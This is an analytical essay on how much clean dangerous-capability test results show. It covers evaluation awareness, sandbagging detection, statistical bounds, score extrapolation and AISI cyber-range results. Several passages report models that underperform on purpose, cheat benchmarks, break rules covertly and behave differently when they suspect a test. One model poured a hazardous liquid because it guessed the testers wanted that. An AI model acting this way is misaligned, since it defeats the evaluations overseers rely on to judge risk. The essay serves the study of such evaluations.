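*SayDo* (2026), which tests models that control robots, finds that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of episodes when its reasoning showed suspicion of a test, and in 39% of other episodes. Two other open-weight models also acted unsafely less often when they showed suspicion, but the researchers conclude that awareness of being tested did not systematically influence outcomes. In one episode, a model suspected a test, decided that the testers probably wanted it to pour a hazardous liquid, and poured it.

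Such comparisons cannot separate the effect of awareness from the effect of the situation, because some tasks may both look artificial and discourage unsafe behaviour. They also become harder as models suspect tests more often. If a model suspects a test in 96% of 1,000 episodes, only 40 episodes without suspicion remain for comparison. Changing the model's awareness directly is more informative. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights September 25* summarises an experiment in which researchers edited the written reasoning of two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini. Removing awareness raised the rate of covert rule-breaking from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting it lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%.

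A simpler intervention is to tell the model that it is in a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that adding one line about a benchmark cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but cut Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The post calls these results tentative because they come from a few days' work and a single artificial task. They suggest that two neighbouring versions of a model can respond very differently to a test. If so, a check on one version would not validate tests of the next.

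None of these experiments shows a model hiding a dangerous skill, since cheating less or breaking fewer rules is not the same as doing worse at a task. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) finds that models behave differently depending on what kind of test they think they are taking, and that they were more likely to comply when they thought it was a test of capabilities. That is mildly reassuring for capability tests, unless the model also expects a high score to have consequences it wants to avoid.

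Published figures on evaluation awareness often leave its effect on behaviour unclear. Anthropic reported signs of evaluation awareness linked to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 32–36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company said little about how, or how much, awareness changed those choices. The criticism is fair because an evaluator needs the size and direction of the effect to adjust a test result. Anthropic had tried a more direct approach with Opus 4.6, suppressing the model's internal representations of being tested and repeating several evaluations, including one of biology knowledge.

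### Estimating sensitivity on known cases

To measure sensitivity, an evaluator needs models known to have the capability. These might be older models whose abilities were discovered later, or models trained to have a harmless but comparable skill. To study sandbagging, researchers use password-locked models, which are trained to do badly unless the prompt contains a password. The researchers can measure the true ability with the password, then check whether an evaluator without it gets the same result.

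Taylor and colleagues ran a contest to test whether hidden abilities could be detected. One team prepared five models, making two hide abilities on some tasks and giving the three honest ones odd but harmless habits. The other team had 160 person-hours to identify the two by reading transcripts, trying different prompts and examining the models' internal activity. It classified only one of the five correctly, missing one of the models that hid abilities and suspecting all three honest ones.

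The team then had 80 more hours and permission to train the models. Training a model on a single correct example of a task recovered its full performance on that task. This exposed one of the two models, but the team still classified only two of the five correctly. The other model hid its ability on a task that required software tools, and the team ran out of time to adapt its training method to such tasks. Later analysis showed that the method would have raised that model's score by about 35 percentage points. So a method's sensitivity in practice depends on how much time the evaluators have and which tasks they try it on.

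Training also raised the scores of some honest models, by 10 points in two cases, so it is a poor way to prove deception. This problem matters less to a developer who only wants to know how capable a model could be. For now, Taylor and colleagues recommend training models on examples of the test task to remove possible sandbagging, even when no one suspects it. Training on other tasks did not reliably expose a model that hid only one ability.

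Zero-failure statistics can quantify the evidence from such a validation. If a test detects all n known cases, the exact 95% lower bound on its sensitivity is 0.05^(1/n).

| Known cases, all detected | 95% lower bound on sensitivity |
|---|---|
| 2 | 22% |
| 5 | 55% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 20 | 86% |
| 59 | 95% |

One-example training worked on both of the contest's final hidden-ability models, but two successes alone show only that the detection rate is at least 22%, at 95% confidence. Even that bound assumes the two results were independent, although both models came from the same original model. Taylor and colleagues decline to estimate detection rates from ten models (including five from a practice round) and one team of evaluators. Even if a test caught all twenty of its known cases, its miss rate could still be as high as 14%. At that miss rate, if every miss had the same cause, repeated negative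 tests would lower a 10% prior that the capability was present only to 1.5%.

The larger uncertainty is whether the known cases resemble the unknown ones. Taylor and colleagues warn that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that hide abilities in pursuit of their own goals. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* also used only tasks with clear right answers. Methods that look for deception in a model's internal activity also vary in accuracy between models and generalise poorly to other kinds of deception, according to *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026).

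Known cases are also often the easiest to find. AISI checked an automated monitor for cheating against examples people had identified by hand, and treated the monitor's counts as lower bounds. If people and the monitor overlook the same subtle cases, the estimated sensitivity will be too high. A developer can partly correct for this by keeping old checkpoints, retesting them when better elicitation methods appear, and counting any newly found capability as one the original tests missed.

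### When sensitivity falls as capability grows

If a model isn't hiding its abilities, tests should miss a dangerous capability less often as the model improves. A model that has just reached the threshold may succeed too rarely for a few attempts to show it, while one far above the threshold is hard to overlook. Clean results late in a run would therefore be especially strong evidence that the capability is absent. But if better models are also better at recognising tests and hiding abilities, the tests could become less sensitive when they matter most.

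The rate at which models recognise tests has risen quickly. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reported rates of 1–2% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6% for experimental models trained with reinforcement learning. These figures and AISI's 96% come from different tests, so an exact trend can't be calculated from them. If a model hid a capability whenever it recognised a test, and recognised each test independently, it would hide the capability in all five of five otherwise perfect tests 0.04% of the time at a recognition rate of 20.6%, and 82% of the time at 96%.

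Anthropic's assessments have become more cautious. Its February *Risk Report* (2026) judged that Opus 4.6 was not deceptive enough to invalidate the company's evidence. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes, and that relevant capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

In the twenty-doubling run, suppose sensitivity is 0.8 through the fifteenth test and then falls by 0.15 at each test, to 0.05 at the twentieth. With independent misses and a hazard rate of 0.05 per doubling, the chance that the latest checkpoint has the capability is 12%, compared with 1.3% if sensitivity had stayed at 0.8. The average sensitivity over all twenty tests is still 0.69. Using that average for every test would give a risk of only 2.3%, because most of the sensitive tests came before the period in which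 a missed onset is most likely.

Running more tests may add very little evidence if sensitivity keeps falling. Suppose the capability was present from the start, misses are independent, and sensitivity halves with each test, from 0.8 to 0.4, 0.2 and so on. The chance of a clean record then never drops below 7.8%, however many tests the developer runs. If sensitivity stayed at 0.8, a model with the capability would pass two tests only 4% of the time. Two clean tests at that steady sensitivity are therefore stronger evidence that the capability is absent than any number of clean tests with halving sensitivity.

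## Do scores below the threshold say more than a count of clean tests?

A count of clean tests leaves out most of what the testers measured. If the threshold is a score of 50, models that score 5 and 49 both test clean, although the second is much closer to onset. When no product fails during a test, reliability engineers often use similar information by measuring how much each item has worn and extrapolating to the level of wear at which it would fail.

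Suppose ten tyres have each run for 20,000 km, their tread has worn from 8 mm to 6 mm, and a tyre counts as failed at 1.6 mm. Counting failures gives a 95% upper bound of 26% on the chance that a tyre fails in the next 20,000 km, assuming a constant hazard rate. The tread gives a much more definite forecast. If wear continues at 1 mm per 10,000 km, the tyres should all fail at around 64,000 km.

### Modelling the score at each checkpoint

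To do the same for a training run, a developer needs a graded score, a curve for how the score grows, and the capability threshold on the same scale. Suppose the test in the twenty-doubling run gives partial credit and is marked out of 100, with the threshold at 50. The model scored zero on the first ten tests, so the developer leaves them out. The remaining scores, invented for this example, are as follows.

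| Doublings | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 16 | 17 | 18 | 19 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 23 | 26 | 29 | 31 | 34 | 32 | 35 | 37 | 39 | 44 |

The best-fitting straight line is

m(t) = 42 + 2(t − 20)

It rises by two points per doubling and reaches 50 at 24 doublings, or 1.7 × 10^27 operations. The scores typically miss the line by 1.5 points. If these misses are independent test noise, the standard error of the line at exposure t is

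1.5 × √(1/10 + (t − 15.5)²/82.5)

Here 10 is the number of scores, 15.5 is their average exposure, and 82.5 is the sum of their squared distances from that average. The 95% error band extends 2.3 standard errors on each side of the line, which is ±2.0 points at 20 doublings and ±3.4 points at 24.

Since the line rises, the chance that onset has come by exposure t is the chance that the true line is at or above the threshold there:

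Pr(T ≤ t) = Pr(m(t) ≥ 50)

With a standard default prior on the line, this comes from Student's t distribution, which is like the normal distribution but has thicker tails because the size of the noise is uncertain. The third column below gives the result, and the last column repeats the flat-prior forecast from the count of twenty clean doublings.

| Doublings | Line | Chance of onset by then, independent residuals | Correlated residuals | Count of clean tests only |
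|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 44 | 0.02% | 0.7% | 4.8% |
| 22 | 46 | 0.5% | 4.7% | 9.1% |
| 23 | 48 | 8.5% | 20% | 13% |
| 24 | 50 | 50% | 50% | 17% |
| 25 | 52 | 87% | 75% | 20% |
| 26 | 54 | 97% | 88% | 23% |

The risk estimated from the scores is much lower than the estimate from the count for the next doubling, but much higher for six more doublings. A developer who used only the count would worry too much about the first doubling and too little about the rest.

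### Correlated residuals

The fourth column allows for dependence between checkpoints, which earlier reduced twenty clean tests to a single trial. Here the dependence enters through the residuals, the gaps between the scores and the line. Part of each residual is fresh test noise. Another part comes from the model itself, which might be ahead of the trend because of a useful batch of training data. The next checkpoint would still have most of that lead.

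Suppose residuals have a correlation of 0.5 at neighbouring checkpoints, 0.25 at checkpoints two doublings apart, and so on. The ten scores then fix the average level of the line only about as well as four independent scores would. The residuals also come out too small, because the fitted line shifts towards any deviation that several checkpoints share. Allowing for both effects widens the error band at 24 doublings from ±3.4 to ±6.1 points, and the 95% range for onset from 22.6–26.1 doublings to 21.6–28.5.

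Testing ten times as often would average out the test noise but not the inherited part. A developer also can't easily estimate the correlation from one run. Even if the true correlation between neighbouring residuals were 0.5, ten residuals around a fitted line would have a correlation of only about 0.1 on average, so the 0.06 in the example doesn't establish independence. Other runs of the same recipe, for example with different random seeds, would provide a better estimate.

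A simple way to check an extrapolation is to hide the latest results and try to predict them. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) backtested six forecasting methods this way. Some predicted benchmark scores directly from compute or release date. Others first predicted an intermediate measure, such as a model's general performance across benchmarks, then converted it into a score. In the invented run, a line fitted to the first seven scores predicts 37.6, 39.5 and 41.4 for the last three tests, which came out at 37, 39 and 44. The line puts onset at 24.6 doublings, close to the later estimate. This backtest supports forecasts about three doublings ahead, if training continues in the same way.

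### Success rates too small for an ordinary test

The first ten tests in the example were useless for the forecast because the model scored zero on all of them. A score of zero in 100 attempts is likely whether the true success rate is one in a thousand or one in a million. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, measured very low success rates by sampling far more answers. Their method, PassUntil, has a model attempt a question until it has succeeded r times, usually once or twice, with a limit of around 100,000 attempts. It estimates the success rate as r/K, where K is the number of attempts. Small models that would have scored zero on an ordinary test had success rates of around one in 100,000, which rose steadily with model size.

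Hu and colleagues derived a curve for this rise. To give a correct answer, a model has to produce each of its tokens, so the chance of success is the product of the tokens' probabilities. The loss on each token (minus the logarithm of its probability) tends to fall as a power of the number of parameters N. If all the losses fall at the same rate towards zero, and one correct answer is much more likely than the others, the success rate is

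P = exp(−cN^(−α))

So ln(−ln P) plotted against ln N is a straight line. The researchers trained two series of models on different data mixtures, fitted the curve to those with 0.03 to 1.5 billion parameters, and predicted the success rate of a model with 2.4 billion. The table shows their predictions from fitting each question separately.

| Task | Predicted | Actual | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming problems, first series | 5.987% | 5.990% | 0.05% |
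| Programming problems, second series | 4.402% | 4.279% | 2.9% |
| Questions about dates | 0.352% | 0.346% | 1.7% |
| Naming a film from emoji | 0.311% | 0.261% | 19% |

The 0.05% error highlighted in the abstract is the best of the four and is probably partly luck. Even an error of 19% is small for a task on which ordinary tests show nothing. However, the target model was only 1.6 times as large as the biggest model in the fit, and these were separate models of different sizes, not checkpoints of one run. The method also needs tasks on which random guessing never succeeds. On a question with four options, guessing is right 25% of the time, which would hide a success rate of one in 100,000.

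Attempts by one checkpoint at one fixed prompt are independent trials when each starts afresh, so the bounds for independent trials apply. If none of 100,000 attempts succeeds, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is 0.003%. This bound applies only to that checkpoint and prompt.

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck et al., 2026) applies this kind of bound to the chance of a harmful answer. The lower bound is always zero when sampling finds no harmful answer, so the paper uses a search to raise it. A model's possible answers form a tree in which every branch has a known probability. The search follows branches that the model's internal activity suggests are likely to become harmful, and adds up the probabilities of the harmful answers it finds. The total can't exceed the true probability, even if the search is poor. The method can therefore prove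 that a harmful answer is possible when sampling has found none, but it can't prove that harmful answers are rare.

Some attackers revise their prompt after each failure, so their attempts are not independent. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (Davidov, Feldman and colleagues, 2025) treats the problem as survival analysis. The event is the first unsafe answer, time is measured in answers, and an observation is right-censored if the prompt's sampling budget runs out first. For a new prompt, the method predicts a number of answers that will probably all be safe. Its guarantee holds under any dependence among answers to the same prompt, but the prompts must be independent draws from one population. Testers must also fix each prompt's budget before seeing its answers, to avoid informative censoring.

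### Forecasting rare outputs from the most dangerous prompts

A released model may receive billions of prompts, and testers can try only a tiny share of them. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used a small set of prompts to estimate how likely the worst prompt in a large set would be to produce a given harmful output. They measured this chance, called the elicitation probability, for each test prompt. They then looked at how the highest of these probabilities grew with the number of prompts.

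The method comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the tail of a distribution takes one of three forms. Jones and colleagues assumed the Gumbel form for a transformed probability, −ln(−ln p). Under this assumption, the transformed probability rises linearly with the logarithm of the number of prompts. They fitted the line to the ten highest values in the test set.

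In an invented example, the top prompt in a hundred has an elicitation probability of 10^-6 and the top prompt in a thousand has 10^-4. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it shrinks by another third with every tenfold increase in the number of prompts, it will be 2.67 for the top prompt in 10,000 and 1.78 for the top prompt in 100,000, which is a probability of 1.7%. Testers who tried a thousand prompts once each would almost certainly have seen no harmful output.

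Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. Underestimates matter most because they make a model look safer than it is. The forecast was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the transformed values.

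The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. If this average and the 72% cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The errors were this large partly because each forecast relied on only ten values. Jones and colleagues also assumed that users send the same kinds of prompts as testers, which a determined attacker wouldn't. Most of their experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, since sampling complete answers would have taken much more compute.

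*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) takes 309 queries with 25 paraphrases each, estimates the risk on 30% of the resulting 7,725 prompts, and uses these estimates to predict the worst case among the rest. If a share F of the test prompts has a risk below some limit, the chance that at least one of n new prompts exceeds it is 1 − F^n. The predictions were reliable at several limits. They would be less impressive if both groups contained paraphrases of the same query, because the new prompts would then closely resemble the old ones.

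*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) changes the model instead of the forecasting method. It fine-tunes the model so that its scores on a small set of tasks better predict its worst score on a larger set. The researchers chose to extrapolate partly because methods that deliberately produce many failures during testing could be dangerous. Later training could undo the improvement in the forecasts.

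All of these forecasts extrapolate from a few prompts to many at one checkpoint. They help a developer decide whether to release that checkpoint. To predict anything about the next doubling, the developer would have to repeat the measurement at several checkpoints and extrapolate the highest elicitation probability, as with any other score.

### Are abrupt jumps real?

Extrapolation works only if earlier scores show how capability is growing. In 2022 Wei and colleagues described many tasks on which language models scored no better than chance until they reached a certain size, then improved sharply. They called these abilities emergent, meaning that smaller models lacked them and larger ones had them, so nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from the smaller models' results.

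Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the scoring often produced the jump. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and earns a point only if all ten are right. If errors are independent, a model that gets each token right 50% of the time earns the point 0.1% of the time. This rises to 2.8% at 70% accuracy per token and 35% at 90%. The all-or-nothing score seems to jump even though accuracy per token rises steadily. Small test sets make the jump look sharper, because a low success rate can show up as zero.

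Hu and colleagues accept the point about small test sets but not the one about scoring. They argue that people care whether the whole answer is right, and that a smoother measure does not explain why whole-answer accuracy suddenly improves. This objection is fair if the aim is to explain emergence, but it matters less for a forecast. A developer who knows that accuracy per token has risen from 50% to 70% has useful warning, even if the harm requires all ten tokens to be correct.

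PassUntil also showed that better measurement does not make every ability predictable. On five of eight tasks that required learning an unusual pattern from examples in the prompt, success rose smoothly but faster than the fitted curve, which the paper calls accelerated emergence. On the other three, the smallest models never succeeded, even in 100,000 attempts. Hu and colleagues proved that needing several reasoning steps can't cause accelerated emergence if each step follows the curve, because the hardest step increasingly limits the model and growth slows.

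They suggest instead that a model may have more than one way to solve a task, which could make a forecast wrong. In an invented example, −ln P after t doublings is 8 × 0.95^t for a crude method and 40 × 0.8^t for a better one.

| Doublings | Success rate, crude method | Success rate, better method |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03% | practically 0 |
| 5 | 0.2% | 0.0002% |
| 10 | 0.8% | 1.4% |
| 15 | 2.5% | 24% |

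A developer who fitted the curve to the first five doublings would forecast 2.5% at fifteen. The developer would be unlikely to detect the better method at that stage, because it would succeed about once in 500,000 attempts, compared with about once in 500 for the crude method. Hu and colleagues found that a curve that allows for two methods fitted their tasks better, but they call their test of this explanation superficial.

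Later work supports a middle position. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports research that used simpler proxy tasks to predict abilities that appeared later. Emergent abilities were harder to predict than others but still partly predictable. But the small Pythia models discussed earlier did acquire some capabilities abruptly within a run. A better test therefore removes some jumps but not all of them. A developer whose curve has risen smoothly so far can't tell from it which kind to expect.

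### What fine-tuning can reveal early

If a small amount of extra training gives a model an ability, the model was probably close to acquiring it. In 2024 Snell and colleagues used this idea to forecast when abilities would emerge. They fine-tuned language models of several sizes on a task and found that the ability emerged in smaller models than it did with prompting alone, and in even smaller models when they used more examples. They fitted this trend to estimate how large a model would need to be to have the ability without fine-tuning. In some cases they correctly predicted whether models trained with up to four times as much compute would have it.

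Four times the compute is two doublings, so such a forecast could extend the running example from 20 doublings to 22. Suppose copies of the model reach the threshold at 16 doublings after training on 10,000 examples, at 18 after 1,000 and at 20 after 100. If each tenfold reduction in examples delays onset by two doublings, ten examples will be enough at 22 doublings. Ten examples fit in a prompt, so anyone with access to the model could then bring out the capability.

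This test is informative even when ordinary scores are zero. It is less suitable if the fine-tuning examples teach the skill from scratch, because the results would then depend as much on the quality of the examples as on the model. The developer also has to create copies of the model that have the dangerous capability, and then store them securely or delete them.

### Pretraining loss as a predictor

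Developers already record one graded measure throughout pretraining, called the loss or log-perplexity. As Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, it is the average, over all the tokens in a text, of minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token. A loss of 0.99 means that the geometric average of the probabilities the model gave to the correct tokens was about 37%, and a loss of 0.76 means it was about 47%.

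In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's record of this measure and proposed that developers use it to inform shared safety standards. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, regards most AI methods as ways to harness an intelligence that comes from learning to predict text. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on OpenAI's own held-out data, and GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics, and OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities between 0.70 and 0.68.

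A developer who uses loss to predict onset has to forecast the loss and decide which loss corresponds to the capability threshold. The forecast can work well within one recipe. The losses of Hu and colleagues' models followed a standard scaling law even though training temporarily went wrong in the two largest. But the forecast can fail badly when the recipe changes. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's record. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. Extending the first line by nine months would have given a fall of less than 0.02, while the second line gives 0.12.

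The shape of OpenAI's curve is open to some doubt. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) mentions the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that it could be an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz thinks this unlikely, but notes that OpenAI admits the held-out data set is small. The horizontal axis is also a problem here because it shows dates, and Raschka would like to see the same plot against training compute.

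The second step, from loss to capability, caused the larger dispute. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* by publishing its losses. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. The most important for forecasting is that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. A Chinese news report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), gives the figures, including capability scores from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number.

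| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic's internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Each company measured its models' losses on its own data, so the two companies' losses are not comparable. A line through GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 would predict a score of about 128 for o3, which scored 149. The same line happens to predict 178 for GPT-6.2 Astra, which has a loss of 0.761 and scored 176.4. A forecaster who checked only that model would have been much too confident in the line.

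Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, quotes Kaplan's conclusion that loss tends to set a lower bound on capability but no upper bound. A very low loss can suggest that a model probably has a capability, but a high loss can't show that it lacks one, which is what a developer who wants reassurance needs to know.

The other two drawbacks Kaplan lists arise only if a rule is based on the measure. Developers could make their loss look worse at almost no commercial cost, for example by changing the end of the training schedule or using a different training objective. They might also respond to a limit by applying heavier reinforcement learning to smaller pretrained models, which Kaplan suspects would be less safe. In automated audits of four recent Claude models, misbehaviour scores fell from 3.19 for the smallest to 2.67 for the largest. Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary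 because the largest model was also the most aware of being tested.

In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) add an extreme case of gaming, in which a very capable model never produces the letter Z and so has infinite loss on any text containing it. They still think a limit on loss would be better than none, and that auditors would notice such crude gaming. A developer who uses loss privately to forecast onset has no reason to distort it, so the first drawback is the serious one for that purpose.

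### When the trend stops applying

The move from pretraining to reinforcement learning is the clearest case in which past scores can mislead. If the invented run began reinforcement learning after 20 doublings and its score then rose by four points per doubling instead of two, the line would reach the threshold at 22 doublings. The forecast with independent residuals gave that a 0.5% chance. Its error band covers uncertainty about the height and slope of a single line, but not a change in slope.

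Such a change has already happened across the industry. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on its index began to grow 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds a similar change in three of four measures. The exception was a set of unusual machine-learning tasks that allowed only five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning had not focused on such conditions. If so, a developer who tracked only those tasks would have missed the acceleration elsewhere.

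After a change of stage, the developer should fit a new line, which will be imprecise at first. With the same scatter of 1.5 points, the standard error of the slope is 1.06 points per test after three evenly spaced scores and 0.17 after ten. Until more results arrive, the developer could use how fast earlier models' scores rose during reinforcement learning as a prior for the slope.

Compute is also a poor guide to capability when recipes change. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations each. The invented run had used slightly more than that by its twentieth test. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms. A model trained with a new recipe could therefore reach a threshold much sooner than earlier models, which reached it at 24 doublings.

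Finally, the score may not measure the dangerous task. Mowshowitz quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. Larsen and colleagues report that Pachocki listed the gap between perplexity and evaluations that people can act on among the challenges. Tests that give partial credit, for example for completing some steps of a simulated cyberattack, come closer to the task, but the last step may still be much harder or easier than the others.

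In the invented run, someone would have to set the threshold of 50 by judging how the test relates to real harm. If the true danger point could lie anywhere from 45 to 55, the line would reach it between 21.5 and 26.5 doublings. This range is wider than the 95% range from the scores with independent residuals, and more frequent testing would not narrow it. Narrowing it would require comparing the score with performance on the dangerous task itself, ideally for models on both sides of the threshold.

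## What happened when clean records ended?

Some clean records have already ended, so the bounds they supported can be compared with what happened next. The best documented case is in hacking. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) builds cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model must break into without help, and gives each model several attempts. Until April 2026, no released model had completed The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview was the first to complete it, and that two OpenAI models have since completed a much harder range.

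### The hardest range

Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that AISI took five months to design, build and secure it. The security firm SpecterOps helped, and the National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike in earlier ranges, AISI did not plant a weak route for models to find because, according to *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), it wanted to find out whether a model could discover an attack path by itself.

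| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time to solve | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An infrastructure fault unrelated to the model's performance stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run, so an analyst can leave that run out. The other eleven runs all succeeded, which gives a 95% lower bound of 76% on the model's success rate. Counting the interrupted run as a failure would reduce the bound to 66%.

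### What the earlier model's failures supported

If GPT-5.6 Sol also had twelve attempts, the exact 95% upper bound on its success rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/12), or 22%. With five attempts, the bound would be 45%. The formula applies because these are separate attempts by one model.

By the same method, GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate is at least 78%. If the 22% bound had applied to Astra too, the chance of twelve successes in twelve runs would have been at most one in 74 million. The 5% error that a 95% bound allows can't explain a gap that large. The newer models' results don't contradict the bound on GPT-5.6 Sol, which may well succeed less than 22% of the time, but applying that bound to a different model would have been a mistake.

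A forecast for the next model must be based on the number of models tested rather than the number of attempts, and GPT-5.6 Sol is only one model. One clean trial gives an upper bound of 95% on the next model's chance of success, and Laplace's rule puts that chance at one in three. A thousand more failures by GPT-5.6 Sol would not change either figure. Both figures also assume that the two models are exchangeable, which is generous.

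AISI had no long clean record on Zero Energy to rely on, because the Astra models solved the test the first time AISI used it. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) describes GPT-5.6 Sol as the control model, so the older model's failures provide only a comparison. A new test can be too easy for the latest models before it has produced any clean record.

### How the conditions affect the bound

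AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results describe what the models can do rather than what an ordinary user could get them to do. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists other test conditions. The network had automated security controls, but no security team watched for intruders or responded to them. It was smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users. The models had no internet access.

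Because of an error in AISI's set-up, the models also started with access to more internal systems than AISI had intended. They had no login credentials, but in effect they began as attackers who already had a foothold. In the next version, AISI plans to test starting points outside and inside the network separately.

The mistake affects successes and failures differently. If GPT-5.6 Sol had the same head start, it failed at an easier task than AISI had planned. Its upper bound of 22% should then also hold for the planned task, since removing the head start is unlikely to help it. GPT-6.2 Astra's lower bound of 78% doesn't carry over, because a model that always succeeds from inside might often fail to get in. The lack of internet access could have made the task harder, which would make GPT-5.6 Sol's clean record less reassuring.

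Time limits also affect whether a record stays clean. Thesis9 notes AISI's caveat that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting. Each failed attempt is therefore a right-censored observation of how long that model needs. The sixth-fastest of GPT-6 Astra's eleven solves took 42.6 hours, so with a 40-hour limit it would have succeeded at most five times. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest solve took 5 hours and 18 minutes, so with a five-hour limit it would have failed all twelve attempts and had the same 22% upper bound as GPT-5.6 Sol.

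The technology site monkfrom.earth describes a similar effect on The Last Ones. GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview were still completing more steps, on average, as their budgets rose past 100 million tokens. A bound calculated from failures at one budget gives very little information about performance at a larger budget, so an evaluator should report the budget along with the bound.

### Did partial progress give warning?

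The Last Ones records how many steps a model completes, as well as whether it passes or fails. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed considerably fewer steps than GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview.

The older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never solved Zero Energy, so any warning had to come from other tests. Irregular, a company that evaluates models' hacking abilities, had tested it in *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. The model solved 19 of 197 challenges in the FrontierCyber suite and 7 of 11 long scenarios. It also solved all 22 of the medium and hard short challenges at least once, and it found and exploited serious, previously unknown vulnerabilities in several real systems. By these measures, GPT-5.6 Sol was already a capable attacker.

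Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares the two models' average success on the short challenges.

| Type of short challenge | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Network attack simulation | 94% | 100% |
| Vulnerability research and exploitation | 85% | 100% |
| Evasion | 51% | 52% |

The scores rose by at most 15 points, while the success rate on Zero Energy went from zero to 100%. The difference may come from all-or-nothing scoring, an effect that Schaeffer and colleagues pointed out. Suppose an attack has 32 independent steps, all of which must succeed. A model with an 85% chance at each step would complete the attack 0.6% of the time and would have a 94% chance of failing twelve times in a row. A model with a 99% chance at each step would complete it 72% of the time. These figures are only an illustration, because real agents can retry a failed step and Irregular's challenges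 are not the steps of Zero Energy.

Tests on which models already do well also leave little room to measure improvement. If a model scores 94%, its successor can score at most six points higher, however much more capable it is. FrontierCyber left far more room, and Irregular reports that scores on it rose sharply from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra.

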